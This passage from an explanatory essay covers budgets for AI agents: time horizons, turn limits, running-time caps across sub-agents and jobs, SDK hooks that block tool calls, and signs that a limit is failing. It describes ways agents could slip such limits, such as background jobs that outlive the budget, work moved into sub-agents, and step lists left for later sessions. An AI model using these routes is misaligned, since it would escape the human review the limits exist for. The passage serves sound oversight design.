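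Other recent figures also measure tasks by how long they take humans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a stricter 80 per cent success rate. At that rate, it estimates that agents can do tasks that take humans about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. The task length therefore depends heavily on which tasks the evaluators choose.

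None of these figures measures how far ahead an agent plans. An agent could finish a 16-hour programming task by fixing one failing test at a time, without planning beyond the current fix. Another could plan a month of work in one reply and fail at the first step. A long time horizon is good evidence that an agent can complete substantial projects, which matters for safety, but it can't be converted into a number of decisions or primitive steps.

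### Where a turn differs from an option

A language model's turn resembles an option because one choice can start a long stretch of activity. But a designer can study an option's policy and stopping rule before the planner uses it. A language model can write a new program in any turn and run it immediately, so the designer has no fixed list of behaviours to test and time. The closest equivalent is a planner that builds new options while it plans.

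A turn limit also differs from a decision cap in that it counts what the agent does rather than what it considers in one plan. The model can reason about hundreds of future actions in its first turn, even if it is allowed to take only ten of them. If it writes the plan to a file, another session can carry it out. An agent can also take hundreds of turns while reacting only to the latest result. A turn limit is therefore more like Li and colleagues' budget for a whole episode than a cap on lookahead.

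A running language-model agent usually has no discount factor or leaf value for the developer to adjust, because any weight it gives to later results comes from its training. Limiting that weight would require a change to training, such as MONA's approval for each step.

What counts as a primitive step is also a choice. It could be a token, a tool call or a second of computing time, but each leaves something out. For example, counting tokens misses the time a long command takes to run, and counting tool calls misses the reasoning between them. A job may also keep running in the background after the turn that started it has ended, whereas an option does nothing after it terminates.

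### Applying the budget to agents

Even with these differences, time-outs and shared budgets can limit how much an agent does before a person reviews it. A practical unit is *running time*, added up over the main agent, its sub-agents and every job they start. For example, a developer might allow 60 minutes in total:

| Part of the system | Limit for each | Number | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
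| Main agent | 20 minutes | 1 | 20 minutes |
| Sub-agents | 15 minutes | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Test job | 10 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Total | | | 60 minutes |

If the sub-agents and the test job run in parallel while the main agent waits, and its waiting doesn't count as running time, everything could finish in 35 minutes. A 60-minute limit on elapsed time alone would let the main agent start more work in the remaining 25 minutes. When a sub-agent starts its own job, that job's time should count against the sub-agent's 15 minutes, as with nested options.

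Every command also needs a time-out that stops any processes the command started. Otherwise, a script can return at once and leave a background job running. The developer should block tools that schedule later work, or count that work against the same budget. These limits will stop some legitimate jobs partway, such as a long test or a model's training run, and waste the computation already done. Saving progress at regular points reduces this loss, but each restart should need new approval.

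Developers using Anthropic's SDK can put these checks in a *hook*, a piece of their own code that runs at a set point in the loop, outside the model's context. A hook that runs before each tool call can check the shared total and block the call if too little time remains. Anthropic notes that Claude typically responds to a blocked call by trying a different approach or reporting that it can't proceed, so the hook should cover every tool that can start a job, including the general command line.

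### Signs that a limit is not holding

An agent may use several short runs of an option as one long behaviour. A common sign is that the planner restarts the option as soon as it times out, especially if this rises from 5 per cent of runs one month to 40 per cent the next. Each plan still respects T, but people may see fewer real changes of direction than the number of option runs in the log would lead them to expect. If durations cluster just below the time-out, the limit is probably shaping the behaviour, and training may be lengthening options wherever the limit allows.

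The robot's choices give the most direct evidence of whether the limit holds. If a robot with a 350-step limit changes what it does first when a familiar reward is moved from step 600 to step 800, the leaf value or the options' training is probably extending its foresight past the limit.

When a language-model agent's spending or computing time rises but its number of turns stays steady, this suggests that the work has moved into longer tool calls or sub-agents. This is easy to miss in Anthropic's SDK reports because the "usage" field covers only the main loop, while "modelUsage" also includes sub-agents. If the main loop uses 50,000 tokens and the whole system uses a million, 95 per cent of the tokens are used outside the main loop.

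An auditor should also look for anything that continues after the budget runs out, such as background processes, scheduled jobs and queued messages that restart the turn count. Notes left for a later session need more judgment. A summary of finished work is useful to the next user, but a list of steps for the next session extends the plan past the limit.
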